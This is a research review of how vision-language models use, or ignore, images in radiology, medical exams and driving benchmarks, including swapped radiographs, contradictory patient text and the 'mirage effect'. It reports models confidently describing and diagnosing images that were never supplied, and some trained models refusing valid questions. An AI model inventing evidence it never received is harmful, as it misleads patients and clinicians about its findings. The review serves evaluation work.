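Removing the radiograph is a poorer test of whether a model uses the image than swapping it for another patient's. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every radiograph with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5-4B then answered "No" to every question about a finding whenever they answered. Gemma usually declined to answer when given the cat, because the photograph showed no chest. Each model's accuracy was therefore the share of its answered questions for which "No" was correct. That share depends on the model's default answer and the mix of questions, so accuracy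 would be different for a model that defaults to "Yes" or, as some models do, describes an image it wasn't given.

### Hiding the evidence

For every question from MS-CXR, a radiologist had drawn a box around the visible evidence. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out this box. Because a black rectangle anywhere in the image could affect a model's answer, they also blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirrored position on the other side of the chest. The table gives the percentage of correct "Yes" answers that changed.

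| | Evidence hidden | Equal area hidden elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| RAD-DINO with classifiers | 6.3 | 2.8 |

All four systems reacted more to losing the marked evidence, but Qwen's difference was only four points. The RAD-DINO classifiers hardly reacted, although their answers had followed the swapped radiographs best. A system's answers can therefore depend strongly on the radiograph but only slightly on the area a radiologist marked.

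Two of the radiologists in the study took the same test on 100 of these cases. With the evidence hidden, one changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other only 13.3%. The three VLMs in the table fell between them, changing 20.5% to 27.7% on the same cases. The radiologists had instructions to give their best judgement from the rest of the image, which often still contained evidence. Some findings appear on both sides of the chest, and only one boxed area was hidden at a time. A black box over an enlarged heart may also show how large the heart is. When two radiologists rated a sample of 120 boxes, one considered only 58 accurate and the other only 47.

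A model that still answers correctly when the box is hidden has therefore not necessarily failed. Swapping in another patient's radiograph with the opposite label is a stronger test, because the new radiograph should contain no trace of the finding.

Lotfinia and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to their correct answers, and found lower confidence when the answer depended on the evidence in the box. Qwen's average confidence was 82.3% for answers that changed when the evidence was hidden and 93.5% for answers that did not. For Gemma, the figures were 97.9% and 99.7%. Part of this difference is to be expected, since a small disturbance changes a low-confidence answer more easily than a high-confidence one. But every model was also confident when it was wrong, with an average of at least 80.7%. High confidence therefore does not show that a model used the image.

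### The comparison with three radiologists

Two radiologists also answered the ordinary questions for 200 unaltered radiographs, half with the finding and half without. They were right in 86.0% and 82.0% of cases, while the systems were right in 50.0% to 73.0%. The systems that use the image detected about as many of the findings as the radiologists did, but they gave many false alarms, answering "Yes" for 40% to 49% of the radiographs without the finding.

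The radiologists did not take part in the swaps, but these results allow a rough comparison. On a set with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers, the counterpart of the SSP is twice the accuracy minus 100, which is 72 and 64 for the two radiologists and at most 46 for the systems. The radiologists had the clear advantage of seeing the radiographs at 512 × 512 pixels, while the systems saw them at 224 × 224.

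A second set of 80 cases shows how easily such a comparison can mislead. The finding was present in all of them, and many had been difficult for the models. The three radiologists scored 58.8%, 73.8% and 81.3%. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% because it answers "Yes" to every question, and MedGemma-27B-text scored 83.8% without being given the radiographs. From these scores alone, someone could claim that a model had outperformed three specialists.

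The study covers only yes-or-no questions, but the main clinical use of such models is drafting reports, and they may use the image differently for that. Lotfinia and colleagues also left out closed commercial models, because their confidence analysis requires the probabilities behind each answer. Swapping the radiographs requires only the answers, so anyone with access to a commercial model could run that test.

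### The same radiograph with another patient's text

In a hospital, a model would usually receive more text than a one-line question. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, respond when that text contradicts the radiograph.

The 1,000 test cases came from MIMIC-CXR. Half were normal, and half had exactly one of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung. The model received a radiograph and a text about the patient and had to say whether the case was abnormal. In the *text shift*, the text was replaced with one from a patient with the opposite label, so a normal radiograph might come with text describing fluid around the lung. In the *image shift*, the radiograph was replaced with one from a patient with the opposite label. The table gives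 the percentage of answers that matched the original case's label.

| | Matching image and text | Text shift | Image shift | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 17 | 82 | 83 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 83 | 18 | 82 | 83 | 67 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 81 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 20 | 78 | 78 | 50 |

In the image shift, answers are still scored against the old radiograph's label, so GPT-5's high score of 82% does not mean that it read the new radiograph well. Judged by the new radiograph, GPT-5 was right in only about 18% of cases, as in the text shift. Image and text contradict each other in both conditions, and GPT-5 followed the text about four times out of five. MedGemma-4B's accuracy fell from 76% to 28% in the text shift, so medical training did not solve the problem.

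Restrepo and colleagues report that the text shift overturned 66.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers and 61.9% of GPT-5's, but these rates fit their accuracy figures better as shares of all cases. By those figures, Gemini was right in 83% of cases before the shift and 17% after it, so at least 66 of every 83 correct answers (about 80%) must have become wrong. The same calculation gives at least 78% for GPT-5.

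The strongest objection is that following the text may have been sensible. GPT-5 was right in 67% of cases from the image alone and in 83% from the text alone, and it had no indication that the text belonged to another patient. A person equally unsure about the radiograph would also trust the text. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text as a report in some places and as clinical history in others. If it included the radiologist's findings, the models were reading the document that supplied the labels used to score them, and the image could hardly have improved on it.

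The test therefore shows that these models are a poor safeguard against errors in the file, but it does not establish that they cannot read radiographs. When the text belonged to another patient, they mostly repeated the mistake, and a prompt telling them to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

Restrepo and colleagues also gave the models up to five fictitious reports from earlier examinations, such as a knee X-ray or a brain scan. GPT-5 wrote these to suggest the opposite of the correct answer, so if the current radiograph was abnormal, all the earlier reports were normal. With five reports, accuracy fell from 79% to 66% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 85% to 71% for MedGemma-1.5-4B, but only from 86% to 84% for GPT-5 and from 86% to 85% for Gemini 3 Pro. The two commercial models can therefore disregard text about another examination, but they have trouble when misleading text appears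 to describe the current one. One of the five reports was of an earlier chest X-ray, which a doctor would consider relevant, so some of the decline in the weaker models may be reasonable caution.

### Frontier models compared with radiologists

Frontier models have improved quickly on difficult radiology cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five of them on 50 such cases. GPT-5 was right in 31% of those with a plain radiograph, compared with 89% for radiologists and 53% for trainees. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro was right in 51% of all the cases, compared with 83% for radiologists and 45% for trainees.

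The second version of the test evaluates 16 models on 200 cases, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Models and radiologists have to state how confident they are and may answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 possible points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone, so much of the gap in points comes from the models' confident wrong answers. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same weakness in much smaller models.

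The Decoder does not mention any swapped, hidden or missing images in this test. Such controls matter less here than for yes-or-no questions, because a model is unlikely to guess a rare diagnosis from a general question. They would matter if the cases came with a medical history that pointed to the diagnosis, as the results of Restrepo and colleagues suggest.

A simpler test measured how much images contributed to GPT-5's answers without swapping any. Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يفشل في امتحان قراءة صور الأشعة* (2026) describes a study in which researchers showed GPT-5 wrist radiographs and asked, in the same words each time, whether there was a fracture. They gave no medical history, so the wording could not help. GPT-5 gave a clear answer for 370 radiographs, of which 170 showed a fracture. It found 51.2% of the fractures and correctly identified 70.5% of the wrists without one. Its accuracy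 was 61.6%, while always answering "No" would have given 54.1%. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 100, which is what the SSP measures on replacement radiographs, was 21.7. GPT-5 was therefore using the images, but not well. The study did not include radiologists for comparison.

On a Japanese board exam for radiologists, OpenAI's o3 scored 67% from the text alone and 72% with the images, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*. The images added only five points, so the 72% score is not proof of skill in reading them.

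García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on the Spanish entrance exams for specialist training. The best result was 94.8%, but the models did worse on questions that came with an image. Their odds of answering these questions correctly were about a third of those for other questions when they received the image, and about a ninth when they did not. The study's human results come from exam candidates, not radiologists.

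No published study appears to both compare a frontier model with radiologists and swap the images. Lotfinia and colleagues did both, but only with open models. Restrepo and colleagues swapped images for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro but did not test radiologists.

Mosaic Clinical Technologies made a much larger comparison, covering 237,905 CT and X-ray examinations, with specialised models that it is developing and that are still investigational. In a press release, *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study*, the company reports that the models produced about 40% more confirmed findings than the radiologists' original reports, with a similar or lower rate of serious errors. Panels of radiologists reviewed a sample of the findings without knowing whether a model or a person had made them, which is a sound way to check whether a finding is correct.

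A correct finding does not show where the model got it. Mosaic's models receive the earlier examination and the clinical context along with the new scan, so a model could correctly report an old fracture by repeating it from those records. Researchers could measure how often this happens by exchanging the new scan for another patient's and leaving the records unchanged.

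## Answers about images that were never supplied

Sometimes no scan reaches the model, for example because an upload fails. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 about images without attaching them. The models usually described an image anyway, which the researchers call the *mirage effect*. The model makes up the whole picture, whereas in an ordinary hallucination it adds a false detail to a real one.

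### The 200 questions of Phantom-0

The Phantom-0 test has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from radiology to number plates. One is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models received only the question, with no hint that an image was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The *mirage rate* is the share of answers that did neither.

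All the frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked about the same microscope slide, which neither had been given, GPT-5 reported kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to 90–100%.

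These rates may be too high because of errors by the judge. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave the same judging instructions to a smaller model and tested it on answers about black images. A second judge, which had a description of the image, found that 136 answers acknowledged the problem, but the smaller model counted 33 of them as mirages. If GPT-5 made this mistake equally often, a measured rate of 60% would mean a true rate of about 47%.

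### The diagnoses that Gemini invented

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis, without supplying one. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but overall the model named a disease far more often. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

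Each of these requests began with "number of image attachments: 1", although nothing was attached. Some software adds such a line automatically, so the situation is realistic, but the line also encourages a model to describe an image that isn't there. The results come from one model and one wording, and other models may have the opposite tendency. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a complete report on a chest X-ray it never received and reported no acute abnormality.

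Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the skew arises because people mostly collect and publish images when something is visible in them. A model that fills in the most likely image for a question would therefore tend to fill in one that shows disease. They did not test this explanation directly.

### The mirage score

To measure how much of a model's accuracy on a benchmark remains without the images, Asadi and colleagues use the *mirage score*:

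$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}\times 100\%$$

MicroVQA, for example, has 1,042 questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them (456) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score is therefore 43.8 / 61.5, or 71%. The table gives the same calculation for three models on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical knowledge) and MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects). All figures are percentages.

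| | Without images | With images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 |
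| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 |

Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks and report that the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. The figures for medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

They also state that every model scored higher without images than the number of points it gained with them, on every benchmark, but their own figures show two exceptions, both for Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. It also had a lower mirage score than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three benchmarks, which means a larger share of its accuracy came from the images.

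A high mirage score can come from guessing alone. VQA-RAD, one of the other benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. If a model is right 75% of the time with the images and guesses at random without them, its mirage score is 50 / 75, or 67%. Guessing matters less on MicroVQA, where each question has five options. If we subtract the 20% expected from guessing from GPT-5.1's accuracy both with and without the images, its score falls from 71% to 57%. Much of its accuracy on this test therefore comes from neither the images nor luck.

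### A text-only model that beat the radiologists

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer a benchmark's questions from their wording alone. They used Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with three billion parameters that cannot process images. They trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, the largest set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with every image removed. On ReXVQA questions that had been kept private, this "super-guesser" outperformed all the frontier models and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

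The original Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. It must have learned regularities in how the questions and options are written. For instance, correct options might be slightly longer than wrong ones or mention certain diseases more often. Asadi and colleagues do not identify the regularities.

The super-guesser had practised on 100,000 questions of the same kind and the radiologists had not, so its victory is evidence about the benchmark, not about radiology. Nor is it evidence that the frontier models ignored the X-rays. Ahmed and colleagues gave 500 ReXVQA questions to five general-purpose models, which averaged 61% without the images and 74% with them, compared with 25% for guessing. The models could thus get most of their correct answers from the wording alone, but the images still added 13 points.

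### Telling a model that the image is missing

Benchmark builders often look for leaks by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images in two ways, once with this instruction and once without mentioning the missing image. On all three benchmarks in the table, the model was less accurate when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

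They conclude that the model works in two different ways. It relies on obvious clues and general knowledge when it guesses, and also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it answers as though it had the image. Consistent with this, naming the benchmark in the instructions raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, as one would expect if it had learned the benchmark's patterns in training.

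The drop is too consistent across subjects to be luck, but its cause is less certain. The extra instruction also asked GPT-5.1 to write down a reason for its choice, and telling a model that something is missing may make it more cautious. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the two ways of working from the answers and have not observed them inside the model. Whatever the cause, a benchmark builder who only asks a model to guess will miss some questions that the model can answer without the image.

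### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean to repair existing benchmarks. Every model in a comparison first answers all the questions without images. B-Clean removes from the benchmark every question that at least one model got right, and the models answer the rest with the images. In a comparison of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent before and after the removal.

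| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,042 → 240 | 2,000 → 514 | 1,730 → 428 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 → 22.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 → 23.2 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell to 15.4%, below the 20% that random guessing would get with five options. Luck alone would produce a score this low about one time in twenty. The way B-Clean selects the questions is a more likely reason, so the fall doesn't prove that the model can barely read microscope images.

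Suppose a model gives the same answer with and without the image whenever it cannot interpret the image. Some of these answers are right on the full benchmark, but all of them are wrong on the cleaned one, because B-Clean removes every question the model answered correctly without the image. A model whose answers never changed when the image was removed would score 0%, and one whose answers stayed the same only some of the time could easily score below 20%.

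B-Clean also removes questions on which the image helped. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the MicroVQA questions correctly with the images and 456 without them, so it got at least 185 right only with the image. Just 37 of these are among the 240 questions that remain. At least 148 must be among the 346 others that GPT-5.1 missed without the image, which B-Clean removed because one of the Gemini models had answered them without it. GPT-5.1 was right with the image on at least 43% of those 346 questions, but on only 15% of the 240 that no model had answered without it. The cleaned benchmark therefore contains the questions that are hardest in general, as well as those that need the image.

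B-Clean removes more questions when more models take part. Three models guessing at random among five options would remove 49% of the questions, and ten would remove 89%. Ahmed and colleagues applied B-Clean to five models and 500 MicroVQA questions. It flagged 74% of the questions, compared with 71% for pure guessing. The models were not just guessing, because their average accuracy without the images was 57%, far above chance. They must have answered largely the same questions correctly. The share of questions B-Clean removes is therefore a poor measure of how much a benchmark leaks, and Ahmed and colleagues recommend looking at accuracy without images instead.

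Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute and present them only as a way to compare the models involved. Even the comparison is uncertain, because the differences that changed the rankings were small. Rankings changed on two benchmarks, and both times only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. They ended up about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and about ten apart on MedXpertQA-MM.

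### Leaky benchmarks and unused images

These experiments support the conclusion that benchmarks leak answers, but they don't show that models ignore images. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, calls the paper "damning" and takes the top rank without images as a sign that "something is deeply wrong". That is true of the benchmark, since a text-only model can win it. But that model had no images to ignore, so its rank is not evidence of how other models use images.

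Asadi and colleagues do not claim "that models never use images", and their results show that models sometimes do. On the cleaned version of MMMU-Pro, the three models, when given the images, correctly answered 67% to 73% of questions that all three had missed without them. Ahmed and colleagues found a larger effect on questions about scanned documents, where their five models averaged 12% without the image and 89% with it.

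The same five models gained only three points from the images on MicroVQA and one point on MedXpertQA-MM. This could mean that they could not use the images or that the text already contained the same information. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether a model given an image relied on it. Swapping the radiograph for another patient's, as in the previous section, gives better evidence of whether it did.

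Whether a model answers without an image is also separate from whether it uses the images it is given. In tests by Lotfinia and colleagues, both Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B used the radiographs when they had them. Without them, Gemma declined to answer every question about a finding, while Qwen kept 64% of its correct answers.

### Output rules and newer models

OpenAI had tested how its models respond to missing images before *Mirage* appeared, by removing the pictures from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

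The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 34.3% for GPT-5.1 and 88.8% for GPT-5.2 on a version of this test. OpenAI traced part of the increase to prompts with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer". A model can't obey such a rule and also explain that the image is missing. With looser rules, GPT-5.2's rate dropped to 54%, while GPT-5.1's hardly changed.

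This matters for the mirage score because Asadi and colleagues told the models that they "MUST select exactly one answer" on the multiple-choice benchmarks, so a model that picked an option was following instructions. Phantom-0 had no such rule, so its rates are better evidence that models fail to report a missing image. Still, GPT-5's rate was 9% in OpenAI's test and over 60% on Phantom-0, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the questions and the wording around them.

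Tests of 2026 models are less complete. Ahmed and colleagues removed the images from 4,751 questions for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two open models. On average, these models declined 43% of the questions about scanned documents and answered 39%; the other responses were empty. On MicroVQA, which is multiple-choice, they answered 86% and almost never declined. GPT-5.5 returned nothing in 79% of cases without the image and 38% of cases with it, so an empty response doesn't show that it had detected the missing image.

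There appears to be no published mirage rate for the frontier models of late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that, in conversations about health, GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context when information may be missing, but that evaluation was not about images.

### Why training permits it

Ahmed and colleagues derive the mirage effect from the way generative VLMs learn. For these models, the loss depends on the probability of the correct answer. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best possible model that uses it, and the difference is

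$$L_{\text{text}}-L_{\text{best}}=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)$$

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty about the answer for someone who has only the question, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they also have the image. Suppose the image completely settles a yes-or-no question. If the wording leaves both answers equally likely, using the image lowers the loss by 0.69 nats. If the wording already makes "no" 90% likely, the reduction is 0.33 nats, and at 99% it is only 0.06. The more predictable the answers, the less training rewards a model for learning to use the image, much as CLIP's training barely rewards it for learning to use word order.

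This explains why a model might rely on the text, but not why it describes an image that isn't there. Ahmed and colleagues point to a gap in the training data to explain the second behavior. Ordinary training examples always come with the right image, so none of them teaches the model to report a missing one. The argument shows that mirages are compatible with the usual training, but not that every mirage arises this way.

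### A lost upload in a clinic

Suppose a patient uses an app to send a photograph of a mole. The connection drops before the photograph arrives, but the app's message to the model still lists one attachment. The model describes an irregular dark patch and suggests melanoma. A second program turns this into an urgent referral, and a dermatologist's first available appointment goes to someone who may have nothing wrong with them.

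A false all-clear would be worse, because if the model reports that a chest X-ray it never received is normal, nobody has a reason to look again. A radiologist who compares the draft with the actual scan would probably notice the error, but a patient or a program that reads only the text would not. The model's written reasoning does not reveal the error either, because it describes the invented image as fluently as a real one.

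Asadi and colleagues describe this danger but cite no case of it harming a patient. They also found that the models' answers mentioned missing images more often in the companies' own chat applications than when other software called the same models directly. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed most of this advantage.

The simplest safeguard is ordinary software that checks whether an image file has arrived and can be opened before it passes the question to the model. It would catch the lost photograph of the mole, but not a black picture or another patient's scan.

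Asadi and colleagues propose a further check while the system is running. A supervising program runs the model again on the same question without the image and compares the two answers. If they hardly differ, the model may not have used the image. Asadi and colleagues say that in a companion study of models for heart images, a system with such checks had no mirages and kept its diagnostic accuracy. The comparison has to cover more than the final diagnosis. Otherwise, if a model answers "normal" whenever the image is missing, the check would flag every patient whose scan really is normal.

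Asking a model to describe the image before it answers may also help. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested MedGemma-4B on 200 photographs with the main skin lesion covered. The model still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, usually basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When it had to describe the picture first, it declined to diagnose 72%. A clinic would also need to know how often the description step makes the model decline when the lesion is visible.

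A model may notice that an image is missing and still answer. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model received 60 questions from an Italian medical exam with blank images. It remarked on the blank image in 35 cases but declined to answer in only four to six. A doctor can't identify these answers by asking whether the model is sure, either. When challenged without a reason, the model changed 62.5% of the answers it had given with the real image and 51.8% of those it had given without it, so if anything it was more likely to keep an answer that had no image behind it.

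Ahmed and colleagues instead trained models to decline when the image was black or wrong. They paired each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from a different field. In ten open models, the share of invalid images that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages about black images disappeared. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image from the same field, such as another patient's chest X-ray.

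As a side effect, models also declined some questions that came with the right image. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B four times, changing only the random starting conditions, and the share of valid questions it refused ranged from 3.5% to 25%. A hospital would have to measure this rate for the exact copy of the model it installed.

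## Driving questions answered without evidence from the road

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested how twelve VLMs answer driving questions when the images are damaged or completely black, as they could be if a car's camera failed. Several scored about as well without any view of the road as with one, but others did much worse.

### Black images in DriveBench

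Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 camera frames and 20,498 questions, but these all derive from 200 moments of driving and 1,261 original questions. Xie and colleagues took them from DriveLM, an earlier collection of questions about street scenes, and prepared 17 settings. One has clean images, and 15 have a particular kind of damage, such as fog, motion blur or a dead camera. In the last setting every image is black, so the model has only the text. The questions cover four tasks:

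- **Perception**: what another road user is doing, such as turning left.
- **Prediction**: what that road user will do next.
- **Planning**: what the car should do.
- **Behaviour**: how the car itself will steer and how fast it will go.

The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that people and seven of the models answered correctly.

| | Perception, clean | Perception, black | Behaviour, clean | Behaviour, black |
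|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.3 | – | 69.5 | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| Random guessing | 33 | 33 | 25 | 25 |

Guessing gives 33% on the perception questions, which have three options, and 25% on the behaviour questions, which have four.

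On perception questions, four of the seven models lost at most 2.5 points of accuracy without the images, and two of these lost none on either kind of question. The other three lost between 20.5 and 37 points. The average over all seven fell from 56.3% to 42.9%.

The behaviour questions are a weak test of whether models use images. Most models scored close to chance even with clean images, so their accuracy could hardly fall. People scored only 69.5%, partly because a single frame often doesn't show what a car will do next.

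The text of a question can help a model guess the answer. It often names the camera and the position of the road user in the image, and a car at the edge of a side camera's view is likely to be doing something different from one straight ahead. Some answers are also much more common than others. In DriveLM, 78.6% of the questions about the car's own movement have the answer "going straight". Xie and colleagues chose their 200 moments to make the answers more balanced, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "Going ahead" under every kind of damage. If it also gave that answer to every perception question, its score of 50.0% means the answer is right for half of them, and GPT-4o's 59.0% is only nine points better than always giving the same answer.

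GPT-4o's scores of 59.0% and 59.5% don't prove that it ignored the clean images, because it may have answered different questions correctly each time. A better test would be to replace the street scene with one that has a different correct answer, as Lotfinia and colleagues did with radiographs.

### Scores that reward a plausible guess

Many driving questions have no fixed options, and researchers often grade the answers by how much their wording resembles a reference answer. One such metric, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. It then combines the share of the answer and the share of the reference that this series covers. Suppose that the reference is "The car ahead is turning left":

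| Answer | Shared words in order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "The car ahead is turning right" | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| "It turns left" | 1 | 0.22 |

The wrong answer scores almost four times as high as the right one. A model can therefore score well by learning how reference answers are usually phrased, even without seeing the road. On prediction questions, a model trained on DriveLM had by far the best ROUGE-L score, but it fell behind GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B when a language model graded the answers for content.

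This second method, in which GPT-3.5 awards up to 100 points based on a list of criteria, also has weaknesses. GPT-4o scored 75.75 for planning with clean images and 73.21 with black ones. For prediction, it scored 51.30 and 49.05. It kept about 95% of its score without seeing the road. Advice such as "keep a safe distance" suits almost any scene, and the criteria also reward good writing. In one example, GPT-3.5 gave GPT-4o 60 points for a list of important objects, including 25 for clarity and grammar. Another answer's score dropped from 86 to 65 when GPT-3.5 also received the question, and to 60 when it received a description of the object as well.

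On prediction questions, four of the twelve models lost more than 35 points when given black images, and Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 49.35 to 5.57. These drops may reflect safer behaviour, because a model that responds that the road isn't visible would also score badly.

Models sometimes detect image damage without using that information in their answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B named the weather problem 69.7% of the time when asked directly, yet its driving answers hardly changed. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the damage in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, by up to 14.3 points. Some models then replied that they couldn't determine the answer from such an image. A driver would want to hear that reply, but the multiple-choice score counts it as a failure.

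### A preference for yes or no

In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters for fixed habits in answering yes-or-no questions. They wrote 26,788 questions, such as "Should the driver turn on the headlights?", for 520 images. A program worked out the right answers from existing labels for the weather, the time of day, traffic lights and road users.

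The *affirmation gap* is a model's accuracy when the right answer is "yes" minus its accuracy when the right answer is "no". A positive gap means the model answers "yes" too readily. The table gives the results for questions about weather, in per cent, with the gap in percentage points.

| | All questions | Right answer "yes" | Right answer "no" | Affirmation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | 76.0 | 46.5 | +29.5 |
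| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | 67.8 | 65.8 | +2.0 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | 43.8 | 85.8 | −42.0 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | 85.8 | 67.4 | +18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | 72.8 | 79.0 | −6.2 |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3 | 74.5 | 81.5 | −7.0 |

These figures imply that "yes" was right for about 46% of the questions, but Moondream answered "yes" to about 64%. PaliGemma and SmolVLM have the same overall accuracy but would behave very differently in a car. SmolVLM would miss 56% of the cases in which the driver should act or watch out for something, compared with 32% for PaliGemma.

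A model with a large gap may still use the image. Moondream answered "yes" to 76.0% of the questions where that was correct and 53.5% of those where it was wrong. The 22.5-point difference must come from the image or the wording of the questions. On another set of questions, about where road users are and what they will do, Moondream answered "yes" to nearly everything (92.3% where that was correct and 85.8% where it was wrong).

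The preference also depends on the subject of the question. SmolVLM's gap was −42.0 points for weather but only −3.2 for junctions, while InternVL3's was +18.4 for weather and −2.5 for junctions. A developer who measured the gap on one kind of question and corrected for it could make the model worse on another.

All six models did better on night scenes than on clear days. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that "yes" is more often right at night, because drivers need headlights and should slow down, so a model can score well by defaulting to "yes". This explanation fits Moondream, which answered 80.2% of the night questions correctly and 36.6% of the clear-day ones. It fits SmolVLM less well, because SmolVLM tends to answer "no" and should therefore do badly at night, but it scored 79.6%.

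### The same street in fog, rain and snow

To test whether the models respond to the weather, Gangisetty and colleagues took 24 clear daytime scenes and made a version of each with fog, rain and snow. They compared each model's answers for the clear and the altered image. On average, the answer changed in 29.2% of pairs. Moondream changed its answer least often (13.4%) and PaliGemma most often (39.3%).

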